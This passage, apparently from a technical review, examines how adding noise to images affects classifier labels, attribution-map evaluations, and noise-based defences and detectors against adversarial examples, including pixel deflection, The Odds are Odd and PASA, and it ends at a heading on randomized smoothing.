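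Singla and colleagues also trained a network with noise and a gradient penalty outside the core regions. With noise outside those regions, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 52% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on clean images was still about 75%. With noise inside the core regions, its accuracy was 9%, compared with 12% for the ordinary network. This suggests that the new network depended less on the surroundings, since training that only made it tolerate noise should have raised its accuracy in both cases.

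### Blacking out the highest-scoring pixels

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used an attribution map of the network under test to choose which regions to disturb. They computed Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, ranked the pixels by score and turned the highest-scoring ones black. The table shows how many images kept their label. The adversarial patches are visible stickers, computed to make the network label images as "banana", "toaster" or "baseball".

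| Images | Pixels blacked out | Kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 10% | 94% |
| MNIST, clean | 20% | 81% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 20% | 28–47% |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.1% | 82% |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.4% | 67% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.4% | 3–29% |
| ImageNet, with an adversarial patch | 0.4% | 0.3–1.9% |

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.4% is about 200 pixels. A third of the clean photographs changed label after this small alteration, which seems to suggest that a few pixels matter a great deal. However, Jha and colleagues did not test the effect of blacking out the same number of random pixels, which would amount to adding weak pepper noise. A fair control would also need random pixels of similar brightness, because the highest-scoring pixels are never black when the baseline is black, whereas a random choice would include dark pixels that hardly change.

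The difference between clean and adversarial images may also arise because adversarial images often have small margins, so almost any change can flip their labels. Pixel deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones, uses this fragility. The patch results are better evidence that location matters, because most of the blacked-out pixels in the examples lay on the patch.

### Relevance defined by noise

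Some attribution methods use noise to define which pixels are relevant. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep a set S of pixels fixed and replace all the others with random values from a chosen distribution. The expected distortion is

D(S) = ½ E[(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where Φ is the class score, x is the original image, y is the partly randomized one and E is the average over the random values. The relevant set is the smallest S that keeps D(S) below a limit. If the score can only be 0 or 1, this amounts to asking how often the label survives. The label survives with probability δ or more exactly when D(S) is at most (1 − δ)/2.

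Macdonald and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable approximation unless P = NP. Their practical method gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, mixes the pixel with noise in that proportion, and adjusts the scores to keep both the distortion and the sum of the scores low. To test the maps, they started with a random image and restored the original pixels in order of relevance. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell faster than with any of the other methods they tested, including SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP. On colour photographs, it fell fastest only while few pixels had been restored.

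This procedure tests whether the kept pixels are enough for the label, whereas adding noise inside a region tests whether the label needs that region. The two tests can give different results when either of two features is enough for the label. For example, either of the frog's eyes is enough to preserve the label, so adding noise to only one eye doesn't change it.

The relevant set also depends on the distribution of the random values. Suppose an image has two white pixels, a = 1 and b = 1, and the classifier answers "frog" if 2a + b is more than 2.1. We want the smallest set that preserves the label in at least 85% of draws, and we compare two distributions with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12:

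- Uniform: any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
- Mostly grey: the value is 0.5 with probability 2/3, and 0 or 1 with probability 1/6 each.

If we keep a and randomize b, the label survives whenever b is above 0.1, which happens in 90% of uniform draws but only 83% of mostly grey ones. If we keep only b, the label survives much less often under both. The relevant set is therefore a alone for uniform values and both pixels for mostly grey ones. With a threshold of 2.3, keeping only a preserves the label in 70% of uniform draws and 83% of mostly grey ones. If the required survival rate is 80%, a alone is then enough only for mostly grey values.

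Researchers use different noise distributions. Macdonald and colleagues drew Gaussian values with the mean and variance of the training images, while *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) used the mean and standard deviation of the image being explained. An experiment that compares noise distributions should choose the region once and keep it for all of them, because otherwise the region changes along with the noise.

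Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add the noise inside the network instead. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution, replaces each value R in a middle layer with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the usual mean and variance of that value. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The program looks for the λ values that let through as little information as possible while keeping the classification correct. It measures the information in bits, by how far the distribution of Z for this image differs from that of pure noise. A value one standard deviation above its mean, mixed half and half with noise, carries 0.64 bits. The map adds up the bits at each location.

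The measure can only overestimate the information, so Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the network does not need a region with zero bits to classify the image correctly. The network may still use that region when there is no noise. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise, so it does not predict how black and white specks in the same region would affect the label.

Schulz and colleagues also compared the effects of removing relevant and irrelevant regions. They replaced square tiles of the picture with a constant value, once from the highest-ranked tile down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. A random ranking scores 0. For ResNet-50 with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, their method scored 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.54, Integrated Gradients 0.40 and occlusion with patches of the same size 0.16. They had tuned their own method on this measure,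 which may have raised its score. The wide range suggests that an inside-versus-outside experiment could succeed with one attribution method and fail with another on the same network.

### The unfamiliar-input objection

Disturbing a region makes an image unlike the training images, so the classifier may change its label for that reason alone, even if it didn't rely on the region. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) raises this objection against rate-distortion explanations, but it applies to every experiment in this section.

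In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the evidence, and most of the original fall came from testing the first network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

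Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a similar effect when they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 changed many labels even when they removed the least important patches first. After they had removed a quarter of the picture, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the originals. They also removed patches in the order given by LIME. The LIME maps would have seemed to work if they had not also tried a random order, which flipped ResNet-50's labels at about the same rate.

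### Retraining, infilling and random regions

Hooker and colleagues answer the objection by retraining the network, a method they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network's accuracy then depends on what information is left. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradient maps, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of an image, lowered accuracy far more than random removal did.

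ROAR has two weaknesses as a test of the causal claim. The retrained network is not the one that produced the maps and may rely on other pixels. It can also learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 could extract almost as much information about the class from the outlines alone as from the altered images. Noise confined to a bird-shaped region would also show the bird's outline.

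Jain, Salman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training a ResNet-50 on images with random patches removed, so that the missing patches had no connection to the class. In this network, removing the patches that its own LIME map ranked highest flipped labels faster than removing random ones. A noise experiment could similarly train the network on images with noise in random regions, drawn from each distribution to be tested.

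Realistic infilling leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to fill the region with content that fits the rest of the picture, so the result resembles a training image. However, the generative model may restore the evidence it was meant to remove. If it redraws a missing eye from the rest of the face, the classifier's label can stay the same, which makes the eye seem unimportant.

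In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021), Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler tried to reduce this problem by using replacement values that follow the distribution of the data but are as unrelated to the original image as possible. On handwritten digits, these values gave a better balance between changing the image and keeping it realistic than black pixels or ordinary infilling, but only with a small generative model, as a larger one overfitted. Infilling can show whether the network relies on a region, but not the effect of noise there, so a noise experiment would use infilling beforehand to check the region.

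The easiest way to separate the effect of the noise's location from the effect of its unfamiliarity is to test noise in a random region too. If the noise in the high-attribution region and the noise in the random region are equally unlike the training data, a difference in flip rates must come from location. This works best when the two regions have the same shape, because scattered specks and a solid block may not be equally unlike the training data. The experimenter can move the outline of the high-attribution region to another part of the picture, or use the outline of a different image's high-attribution region.

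### Lost evidence or added texture

A rival explanation is that noise adds a misleading texture. The network may still detect the frog's features, but the specks also resemble another class, whose score rises above the frog's.

Some results fit this explanation well. As Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 labelled more and more pictures "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which describe the pattern of black squares better than the photograph. Filling the patches with a random colour for each pixel had much the same effect. The networks that labelled almost every picture "bottle" under strong uniform noise behaved similarly, although that noise was added to the pictures instead of replacing patches.

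The same study used a vision transformer to separate the effect of removing evidence from the effect of adding a pattern. A transformer can process an image with patches deleted, which removes the same evidence as blacking them out but adds no black squares. The transformer kept its labels more often when the researchers deleted patches than when they blacked them out, so the black squares themselves caused some of the label changes.

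A label can also change when nearly all of the evidence remains in place. *LaVAN* (2018) describes patches of noise computed to make a classifier give a chosen label, even from the corner of a picture. The region of the gradient map with the strongest values rarely overlapped with the patch, so an attribution map can miss the area that changed the label. Because these patches were computed rather than random, the result does not measure how often random noise has the same effect.

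In a linear classifier, additive noise removes no evidence, so any change of label comes from what the noise adds to the margin. Salt-and-pepper noise overwrites pixels, so it removes evidence as well as adding to the margin. Additive noise can hide evidence only in a non-linear network, for example by stopping an edge detector from responding to a frog's outline.

The inside-versus-outside design can distinguish between the two explanations if the experimenter also records the new labels and the class scores. A label depends only on the differences between scores, so the experimenter should measure each score relative to the average over all classes.

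| Measurement | If noise hides evidence | If noise adds texture |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate inside the region and in a random region | Much higher inside | Similar |
| New labels | Vary with the image, often the clean image's runner-up | The same few for many images, depending on the noise |
| Scores | The old class falls | The new class rises |
| Realistic infilling of the region | Often flips the label | Rarely flips the label |

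Moayeri and colleagues' results on the first measurement support the explanation that noise hides evidence, while the "bottle" and "maze" labels on the second support the explanation that it adds texture. These findings may both be right, because the images were altered in different ways and to different degrees. Athreya and Rosen's transformer mixed up similar classes such as cats and dogs under weaker noise, as we would expect if the noise had hidden the details that distinguish them.

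Adding a frame of noise around the picture would test the texture explanation more directly, because the frame covers none of the original pixels. A plain grey frame of the same width would show how many labels change from the frame alone. If the noisy frame changed many more labels than the grey one, and the new labels matched those that the same noise produces inside the picture, added texture would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with Gaussian, Laplace and salt-and-pepper noise of equal strength would show whether each distribution tends to produce different wrong labels.

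## Defences and detectors that add noise to the input

Noise can change the label of a clean image, but it can also restore the original label of an attacked one. If an adversarial perturbation makes a network label a frog "cat", adding noise sometimes brings back the label "frog". Some defences therefore add noise to every image before classifying it. Detectors instead compare the network's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, and reject the image if the difference is unusual.

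### Strong enough for the attack, weak enough for the label

The noise in such a defence must be strong enough to overcome the adversarial perturbation but weak enough to keep the labels of clean images. For example, if a linear classifier has two classes and Gaussian noise gives its margin a standard deviation of 0.5, a clean image of a frog with a margin of 1.5 loses its label in 0.13% of draws. An adversarial image on which "cat" leads by 0.1 returns to "frog" in 42% of draws, but one on which "cat" leads by 1.0 does so in only 2.3%. Stronger noise raises all three rates, but with symmetric noise and a flat boundary, an adversarial image can never return to "frog" in more than 50% of draws.

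Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against attacks tuned to find small perturbations. The attacks cut both networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise or compression restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images.

Recovery rates this high suggest that the decision boundary curves around the adversarial images, so that most random changes lead back to the correct class. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the network's largest second derivatives were about ten times as large at adversarial images as at clean ones. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) plotted the average probability of the correct class around adversarial images and found a similar shape, with the errors in a narrow cone and the correct class on either side.

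Whether added noise restores the correct label depends on the attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to an adversarial photograph and made 100 predictions at each strength. As the noise increased, the most frequent prediction changed from the wrong label to the correct one, and then to unrelated labels. With larger adversarial perturbations, the range of noise strengths that restored the correct label narrowed and finally disappeared, although people still could not see the perturbation. Roth and colleagues tested attacks with a fixed budget and found that noise raised the probability of the correct class but did not generally make it the highest.

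Accuracy on clean images falls quickly as the noise gets stronger. Dziedzic and Krishnan's ResNet-18 was 92.6% accurate under uniform noise with a setting of 0.03, 85.2% at 0.07 and 70.7% at 0.1. If the setting is the largest possible change to a value, the corresponding strengths are 0.017, 0.040 and 0.058.

Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, tuned the strength of uniform noise separately for each attack on a CIFAR-10 network. They chose the strength that recovered the most correct labels on attacked images, ignoring the damage to clean images. The fast gradient sign method and its iterated version use a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that succeeds. The table shows the accuracy of the most frequent label over 50 noisy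 copies of each image. It covers only clean images that the network had labelled correctly and attacks that had succeeded, so the accuracies without noise would be 100% and 0%.

| Attack | Size of perturbation | Noise strength | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | up to 0.031 | 0.091 | 47.3% | 16.9% |
| Iterated gradient sign | up to 0.031 | 0.091 | 47.3% | 26.5% |
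| DeepFool | 0.042 | 0.016 | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.023 | 0.023 | 95.8% | 85.5% |

By these figures, the size of a perturbation does not determine how much noise the defence needs. DeepFool's perturbations were the largest, yet noise less than half as strong undid most of them. How far the wrong class leads probably matters more. DeepFool stops soon after crossing the boundary, while the iterated attack keeps increasing the error until it has used its budget. No noise strength worked well against the two attacks with a fixed budget, and even the best one changed more than half of the clean labels.

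Kou and colleagues also examined how clean images come to be mislabelled, using handwritten digits and a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones. As the number of replacements grew, the scores of clean and attacked images of the same digit became more alike, and both kinds of image often received the same wrong labels. After 300 replacements, 78% of the clean eights were still labelled correctly, but some of the others were labelled as twos and threes, as were some of the attacked eights. After 800 replacements, the scores no longer distinguished the digits.

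At moderate strengths, the scores of the noisy copies still contained information that a simple vote ignores. With the strongest noise in the table, a small second classifier trained on these scores, using clean images only, raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 73.8% and accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 16.9% to 28.8%. A network's scores can therefore help identify the correct label of a noisy image even when the network mislabels it.

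### Different perturbations, similar recovery

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared uniform and Gaussian noise with three kinds of compression: removing fine patterns, reducing the number of brightness levels, and keeping only the main components of the image matrix. They plotted the recovered accuracy against the L2 distance between the image before and after the defence. Accuracy peaked at a similar distance and a similar level for all the methods. They concluded that the size of the change matters more than its distribution.

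This comparison is fairer than most, because for pictures of one size an equal L2 distance means an equal noise strength. The linear theory also predicts this result for a network that spreads its weight over many pixels. However, the comparison does not cover noise like black and white specks, and neither uniform nor Gaussian noise has heavy tails. When the researchers placed random noise inside a network, they found that Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave similar robustness there too.

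One result for a different defence suggests that the replacement values can matter. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) replaced random pixels with values taken from a small square around each one. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 87.5% when they used a random neighbour, 72.3% with the average of the square, and about 64% with its darkest or brightest value. With a much larger square, accuracy was 84.6% with a random neighbour and 49.1% with the average.

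The strength of the noise alone cannot easily explain this. Suppose a pixel differs from the average of its square by a, and the values in the square have variance v. Replacing the pixel with the average gives a squared change of a², while replacing it with a random neighbour gives a squared change of a² + v on average. The random neighbour is the stronger noise, yet it gave the higher accuracy in both cases. It also keeps the usual range of values in that part of the picture, so the network may process the result more like a natural image. The comparison covers only attacked images, so it does not show which replacement is safest for clean ones.

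### Attackers who expect the noise

These recovery rates all come from attacks that were not designed around the defence. An adaptive attack looks for changes that still work after the defence has altered the image. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, Dziedzic and Krishnan tested attacks prepared for one kind of noise against defences that used another. The attacker made only a limited effort to adapt. The table shows the accuracy of the defended network.

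| Attack prepared for | Gaussian defence | Uniform defence | Laplace defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 51.5% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Uniform noise | 30.2% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| Laplace noise | 23.8% | 39.2% | 46.7% |
| No attack | 92.5% | 91.6% | 91.4% |

Changing the noise distribution gave little protection. An attack prepared for Laplace noise worked better against the Gaussian defence than one prepared for Gaussian noise. When the attacker could adapt for as long as necessary, accuracy fell to 0%.

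Differences in strength could produce this pattern, since an attack that survives strong noise should also survive weaker noise. The table is not enough to confirm this, because the researchers set each noise by its own parameter: 0.03 for Gaussian and Laplace noise and 0.04 for uniform. If the program used these values as stated, the strengths were 0.030 for Gaussian noise, 0.042 for Laplace and 0.023 for uniform. But the researchers describe the uniform noise as stronger than the Gaussian, and it also reduced clean accuracy more, so the program may have scaled the settings differently. On ImageNet, where the Gaussian and uniform settings were both 0.04, the two defences' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points under each of these three attacks.

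Compression was even weaker against attackers who knew about it. A defence that removed fine patterns kept up to 50% accuracy when the attacker ignored it, but accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker accounted for it.

Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that such defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network has seen the perturbations during training. The best results came from RobustNet, an existing design that adds noise before every convolutional layer in training and in use. Adding noise only before the first layer, which is almost the same as adding it to the image, protected the network less. Combining RobustNet with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone.

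Training with the noise also protects clean accuracy. The researchers added noise to a network's weights instead of its inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 had almost no effect on accuracy or robustness. At 0.02, a network that had not trained with the noise did no better than guessing. Networks trained with the noise tolerated 0.07 and became more robust, although they lost some clean accuracy. The researchers estimate that training with the noise becomes essential when the noise is about as large as the usual spread of the values it disturbs.

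Some of RobustNet's apparent robustness may come from making attacks harder to carry out. Its output changes from one run to the next, so attack programs get unreliable information about how to change the input. An attack that averaged over several runs lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about ten percentage points more than a standard attack did. Averaging over more runs helped little, but that doesn't rule out a better attack.

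### Pixel deflection and the likely object

Pixel deflection, the pixel-replacement defence by Prakash and colleagues, uses an attribution map to decide where to add noise. They reasoned that attacks spread their changes over the whole picture, while the network relies mostly on the object, so noise on the background should disrupt the attack while doing little harm to correct classification.

The program first makes a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. On an attacked image, the map for the top class would highlight the regions that support the wrong label, so the program combines the maps of the top five classes, giving each class half the weight of the one ranked above it. This helps because the correct class usually stays near the top. In 38% of cases, the wrong label was the network's second choice for the clean image.

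The program then picks pixels at random and replaces each one with a random neighbour with probability 1 − v, where v is the map's value at that pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If v is 0.9, it replaces the pixel one time in ten. Finally, it smooths the picture with a wavelet filter, which separates fine from coarse patterns and shrinks the weak ones.

Prakash and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The table shows its accuracy after a single run with different numbers of picked pixels.

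| Pixels picked | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 69.1% | 69.7% |

With 100 pixels and a vote over ten runs, the defence correctly labelled 98.9% of the clean photographs and between 81.5% and 98.0% of those altered by six attacks. The clean photographs were only the 76% of the original sample that the network had already labelled correctly, so 98.9% of them is about 75% of the whole sample, plus any of the network's errors that the defence would correct.

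So few replacements can hardly mask the perturbation. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, replacing 100 pixels with values that differ by 0.1 gives a noise strength of 0.003, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 for the perturbations. The recovery therefore seems to come mainly from the fragility of these adversarial images and partly from the filter.

The filter's contribution varied with the attack. After the Carlini–Wagner attack, the filter and pixel deflection each restored 95.4% of the labels when used alone, and 98.0% when used together. After the fast gradient sign method, the filter alone restored 40.6%, deflection alone 79.7%, and both together 81.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 97.4% with deflection alone and 98.9% with both, which suggests that the filter repaired some of the damage from the replaced pixels.

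Filtering also makes the noise spatially correlated, because smoothing spreads what remains of each scattered pixel replacement over neighbouring pixels. Correlation can raise or lower the flip rate even at equal noise strength, so a designer who filters the noise should measure its strength and its effect on labels after the filter.

### Does sparing the object help?

The map added little to the defence. Prakash and colleagues tested pixel deflection with and without it, omitting the filter in both cases. Adding the map changed the share of attacked images that regained their label from 73.5% to 74.6% for the fast gradient sign method, from 88.0% to 91.2% for its iterated version, from 91.4% to 91.1% for DeepFool and from 93.1% to 95.2% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

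Even these small gains may come from replacing fewer pixels rather than from the location of the noise, because the program does not choose another pixel when the map spares one. A fairer control would use the map of a different image, which would spare a similar number of pixels in unrelated places.

Kou and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and found practically no difference. With and without the map, clean accuracy was 76.0% and accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 36.4%. They suggest that maps may help more on larger images, which have more background. CIFAR-10 objects often fill most of the frame, so a map leaves little room for noise elsewhere.

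There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that sparing the region a classifier relies on helps. In a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation in the L2 norm is proportional to the weights. If a tenth of the pixels hold half of the squared weight, they also produce half of the perturbation's effect. Sparing them protects the clean label but leaves that half of the attack untouched. The idea works better against attacks that spread their changes more evenly than the weights, as the attacks in Prakash and colleagues' tests appeared to do.

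Singla and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained with noise added to image backgrounds learns to depend less on the background, but does not become more tolerant of noise on the object.

Pixel deflection offered no protection against an attacker who took it into account. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced the defended network's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with perturbations of at most 4/255 per value. They also made the network give a label of their choice in 97% of cases. They argue that a defence's success against attackers unaware of it is not useful evidence, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

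### The Odds are Odd

Roth and colleagues expect noise to move an adversarial image's scores back towards the true class, and they expect the scores of clean images to be more stable. Their detector looks for this difference, so the noise does not need to restore the correct label.

Let y be the predicted class, z another class, and f the scores. For noise n, the detector calculates how much the score of z rises relative to the score of y:

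g = [f_z(x + n) − f_y(x + n)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

The detector averages g over many noisy copies of the image, subtracts the usual value for clean training images of class y, and divides by the standard deviation of g for those images. If the result exceeds a threshold for any class z, the detector flags the image and estimates the true label as the class whose result exceeds its threshold by the most.

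Suppose a network gives an image a score of 6.0 for "frog" and 4.5 for "cat", and the average scores of its noisy copies are 5.4 and 5.1. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3, so g averages 1.2. If g has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for clean frog images, the standardized value is (1.2 − 0.2) / 0.25 = 4. This exceeds a threshold of 3, so the detector flags the image, with "cat" as the suggested label.

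The test relies on the classifier's curvature, because g would average zero for every image if the classifier were linear. Curvature shifts the average scores by about the same amount for any weak noise of a given variance, so the choice of noise distribution should matter little.

Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise (which takes one of two values) at several strengths. They drew 256 samples for each combination of distribution and strength, then took a vote across the combinations. Performance did not fall much when they kept only the best combination and drew fewer samples. This result fits that expectation, but they did not compare the distributions at equal strength.

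The detector flagged 99.1% of adversarial images for the largest CIFAR-10 network and at least 99.6% for five ImageNet networks. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.3% to 1.9% for the ImageNet networks. Against attacks designed with knowledge of the noise, it flagged 71% to 81% of adversarial images for three CIFAR-10 networks and wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of clean ones.

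Later evaluations were less favourable. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) reports that other researchers had exposed flaws in the test using attacks with full access to the network. The paper's own study covered nine defences, including this detector and Kou and colleagues' second classifier. The attackers could not see inside the defended networks, but some could query them and adapt. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on adversarial images by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

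### PASA

The PASA detector, by Bhusal and colleagues, measures changes in an attribution map as well as in the scores. It compares an image x with a noisy copy x′ and calculates two quantities:

- Prediction sensitivity: δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁, where Z is the list of scores for all classes.
- Attribution sensitivity: δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁, where IG is the Integrated Gradients map.

Both quantities measure how far the output moves but not in which direction. PASA learns the normal range of each from 5,000 clean images. Bhusal and colleagues describe the final decision inconsistently. In one passage, PASA rejects an image if either quantity is abnormal, but in another it accepts the image if either is normal. The first rule would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

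They argue from a single-layer network that the map should change in proportion to the score. In a linear classifier, though, noise can change the map a lot while its effects on the score mostly cancel out, so the map can add information. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the scores were the better signal for a VGG network and the maps were better for a ResNet. On ImageNet, combining the two clearly beat using either one alone.

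All the noise was Gaussian, and its strength was chosen separately for each image dataset to give the best detection. The table gives the average AUC over 14 attack settings. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Images | Network | Noise setting | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.005 | 0.83 |
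| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | not stated here | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 0.35 | 0.79 |

Bhusal and colleagues call the noise setting a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another. If it is a variance, the standard deviations are 0.07, 0.39 and 0.59 instead of 0.005, 0.15 and 0.35.

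The AUC varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. For the ImageNet ResNet with a budget of 8/255, it was 0.97 for projected gradient descent but only 0.37 for the basic iterative method, a similar attack that took fewer steps. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector generally rated adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, an attack that targeted both the scores and the maps lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.69.

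### Why the two detectors disagree

PASA's results on MNIST agree with Roth and colleagues' assumption that clean images are more stable under noise than adversarial ones. But on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues found that noise changed the scores and maps of clean images more than those of adversarial images. They attribute this to clean images in these datasets lying close to the decision boundary, while adversarial images lie further away. Roth and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 partly support this explanation, with an average distance to the boundary of 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for adversarial ones.

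The type of image cannot be the whole explanation, because Roth and colleagues' detector also worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The strength of the noise may matter more. PASA's noise settings, read as standard deviations, were 30 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 70 times as high on ImageNet as on MNIST. Because the images and the noise changed together, the results cannot separate their effects. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that small amounts of noise easily change the labels of adversarial CIFAR-10 images but not those of clean ones, which also suggests that strength matters.

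Strong noise could reverse the pattern because an adversarial image already differs from the original. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 64/255 changes each value by about 0.25. Adding independent noise of 0.15 raises the total change to only 0.29, while the same noise takes a clean image from 0 to 0.15. If the scores depend on the total change, they should move less for the adversarial image. With a budget of 8/255, the noise raises the total from 0.03 to 0.15, almost as much as for a clean image. As this explanation predicts, PASA's AUC for this attack on the CIFAR-10 VGG network rose from 0.63 at the smaller budget to 0.95 at the larger one. The explanation does not account for PASA's good results against some small perturbations on ImageNet.

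The two detectors also measure different things, so both findings can be true of the same images. Suppose noise lowers a clean image's scores for frog, cat and ship from 8, 2 and 0 to 6, 0 and −2. PASA's prediction sensitivity is 6, but g is zero because the differences between the classes' scores have not changed. On an adversarial image labelled "cat", noise might change the scores from 4, 6 and 0 to 5, 5 and 0. The prediction sensitivity is then only 2, but g is 2 because the score for "frog" has risen by 2 relative to the score for "cat".

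An experiment could settle this by measuring both statistics on the same clean and adversarial images, using the same range of noise strengths for MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the pattern reversed at a similar strength in both datasets, strength would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with uniform and Laplace noise of equal strength would show whether the noise distribution also matters.

### False alarms on noisy photographs

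A detector should accept genuine photographs that are noisy, for example because of poor light. The false-alarm rates above were measured on clean test images from the same datasets used to set the normal values, so the rates for noisier photographs may be higher.

PASA could be especially prone to such false alarms on colour photographs, where it treats unusually small changes as a sign of an attack. If a photograph already has grain with a strength of 0.10, adding noise of 0.15 raises the total to only 0.18, an increase about half as large as for a clean photograph. If the scores also change about half as much, the detector may reject the photograph. This prediction rests on a simple calculation, and testing it would only require adding noise to clean images before running the detector. The test should include black and white specks as well as grain, since a detector such as NoiseCAM may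 accept one and reject the other.

Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter because most images are genuine. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If a tenth of the genuine images are grainy and the detector flags 20% of those and still 1% of the rest, false alarms rise to about 2,900.

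Including noisy photographs among the images that define the normal range would reduce these false alarms. But a wider range lets more adversarial images through, so the designer has to measure the detection rate again.

### What to measure on clean images

A designer should measure a defence's accuracy on all clean images, including those the network mislabels without it. In Kou and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, a defence that randomly resized and padded each image kept 65.7% of the network's correct labels and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. The network's original accuracy was 78.9%, so its overall accuracy would fall to about 54%. The 65.7% figure excludes images the network originally mislabelled, so it doesn't reflect those errors or the defence's corrections.

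The flip rate for each class and the new labels are also useful, because a defence with a low average flip rate can still relabel many images of one class as another. In a traffic-sign classifier, for instance, a few flips from "stop" to "yield" could matter more than many flips between similar speed limits.

The test images should include some with ordinary camera noise, because the defence adds its own noise to any already in the image. The variances of independent noises add, so if a photograph has a noise strength of 0.04 and the defence adds another 0.04, the total is about 0.057. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's test with uniform noise, raising the strength from about 0.040 to 0.058 lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 70.7%. A defence that seems acceptable on clean test images could fail on noisy photographs, such as those taken at night.

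If the defence uses an attribution map to choose which pixels to replace with noise, the designer should compare the clean flip rate under the image's own map with the rate under another image's map, replacing the same number of pixels each time. This shows whether the location of the noise protects the label.

The designer of a detector should count false alarms on noisy images that keep their label separately from false alarms on those whose label changes. Rejecting an image may prevent a mistake if the network now mislabels it, but only discards a usable image if the label is still correct.

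## Majority voting over noisy copies and the choice of distribution

Adding noise to an image only once gave little protection against attackers who expected it. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the most frequent label, and calculates how much an attacker would have to alter the image before that label could change. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

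### From votes to a certified radius

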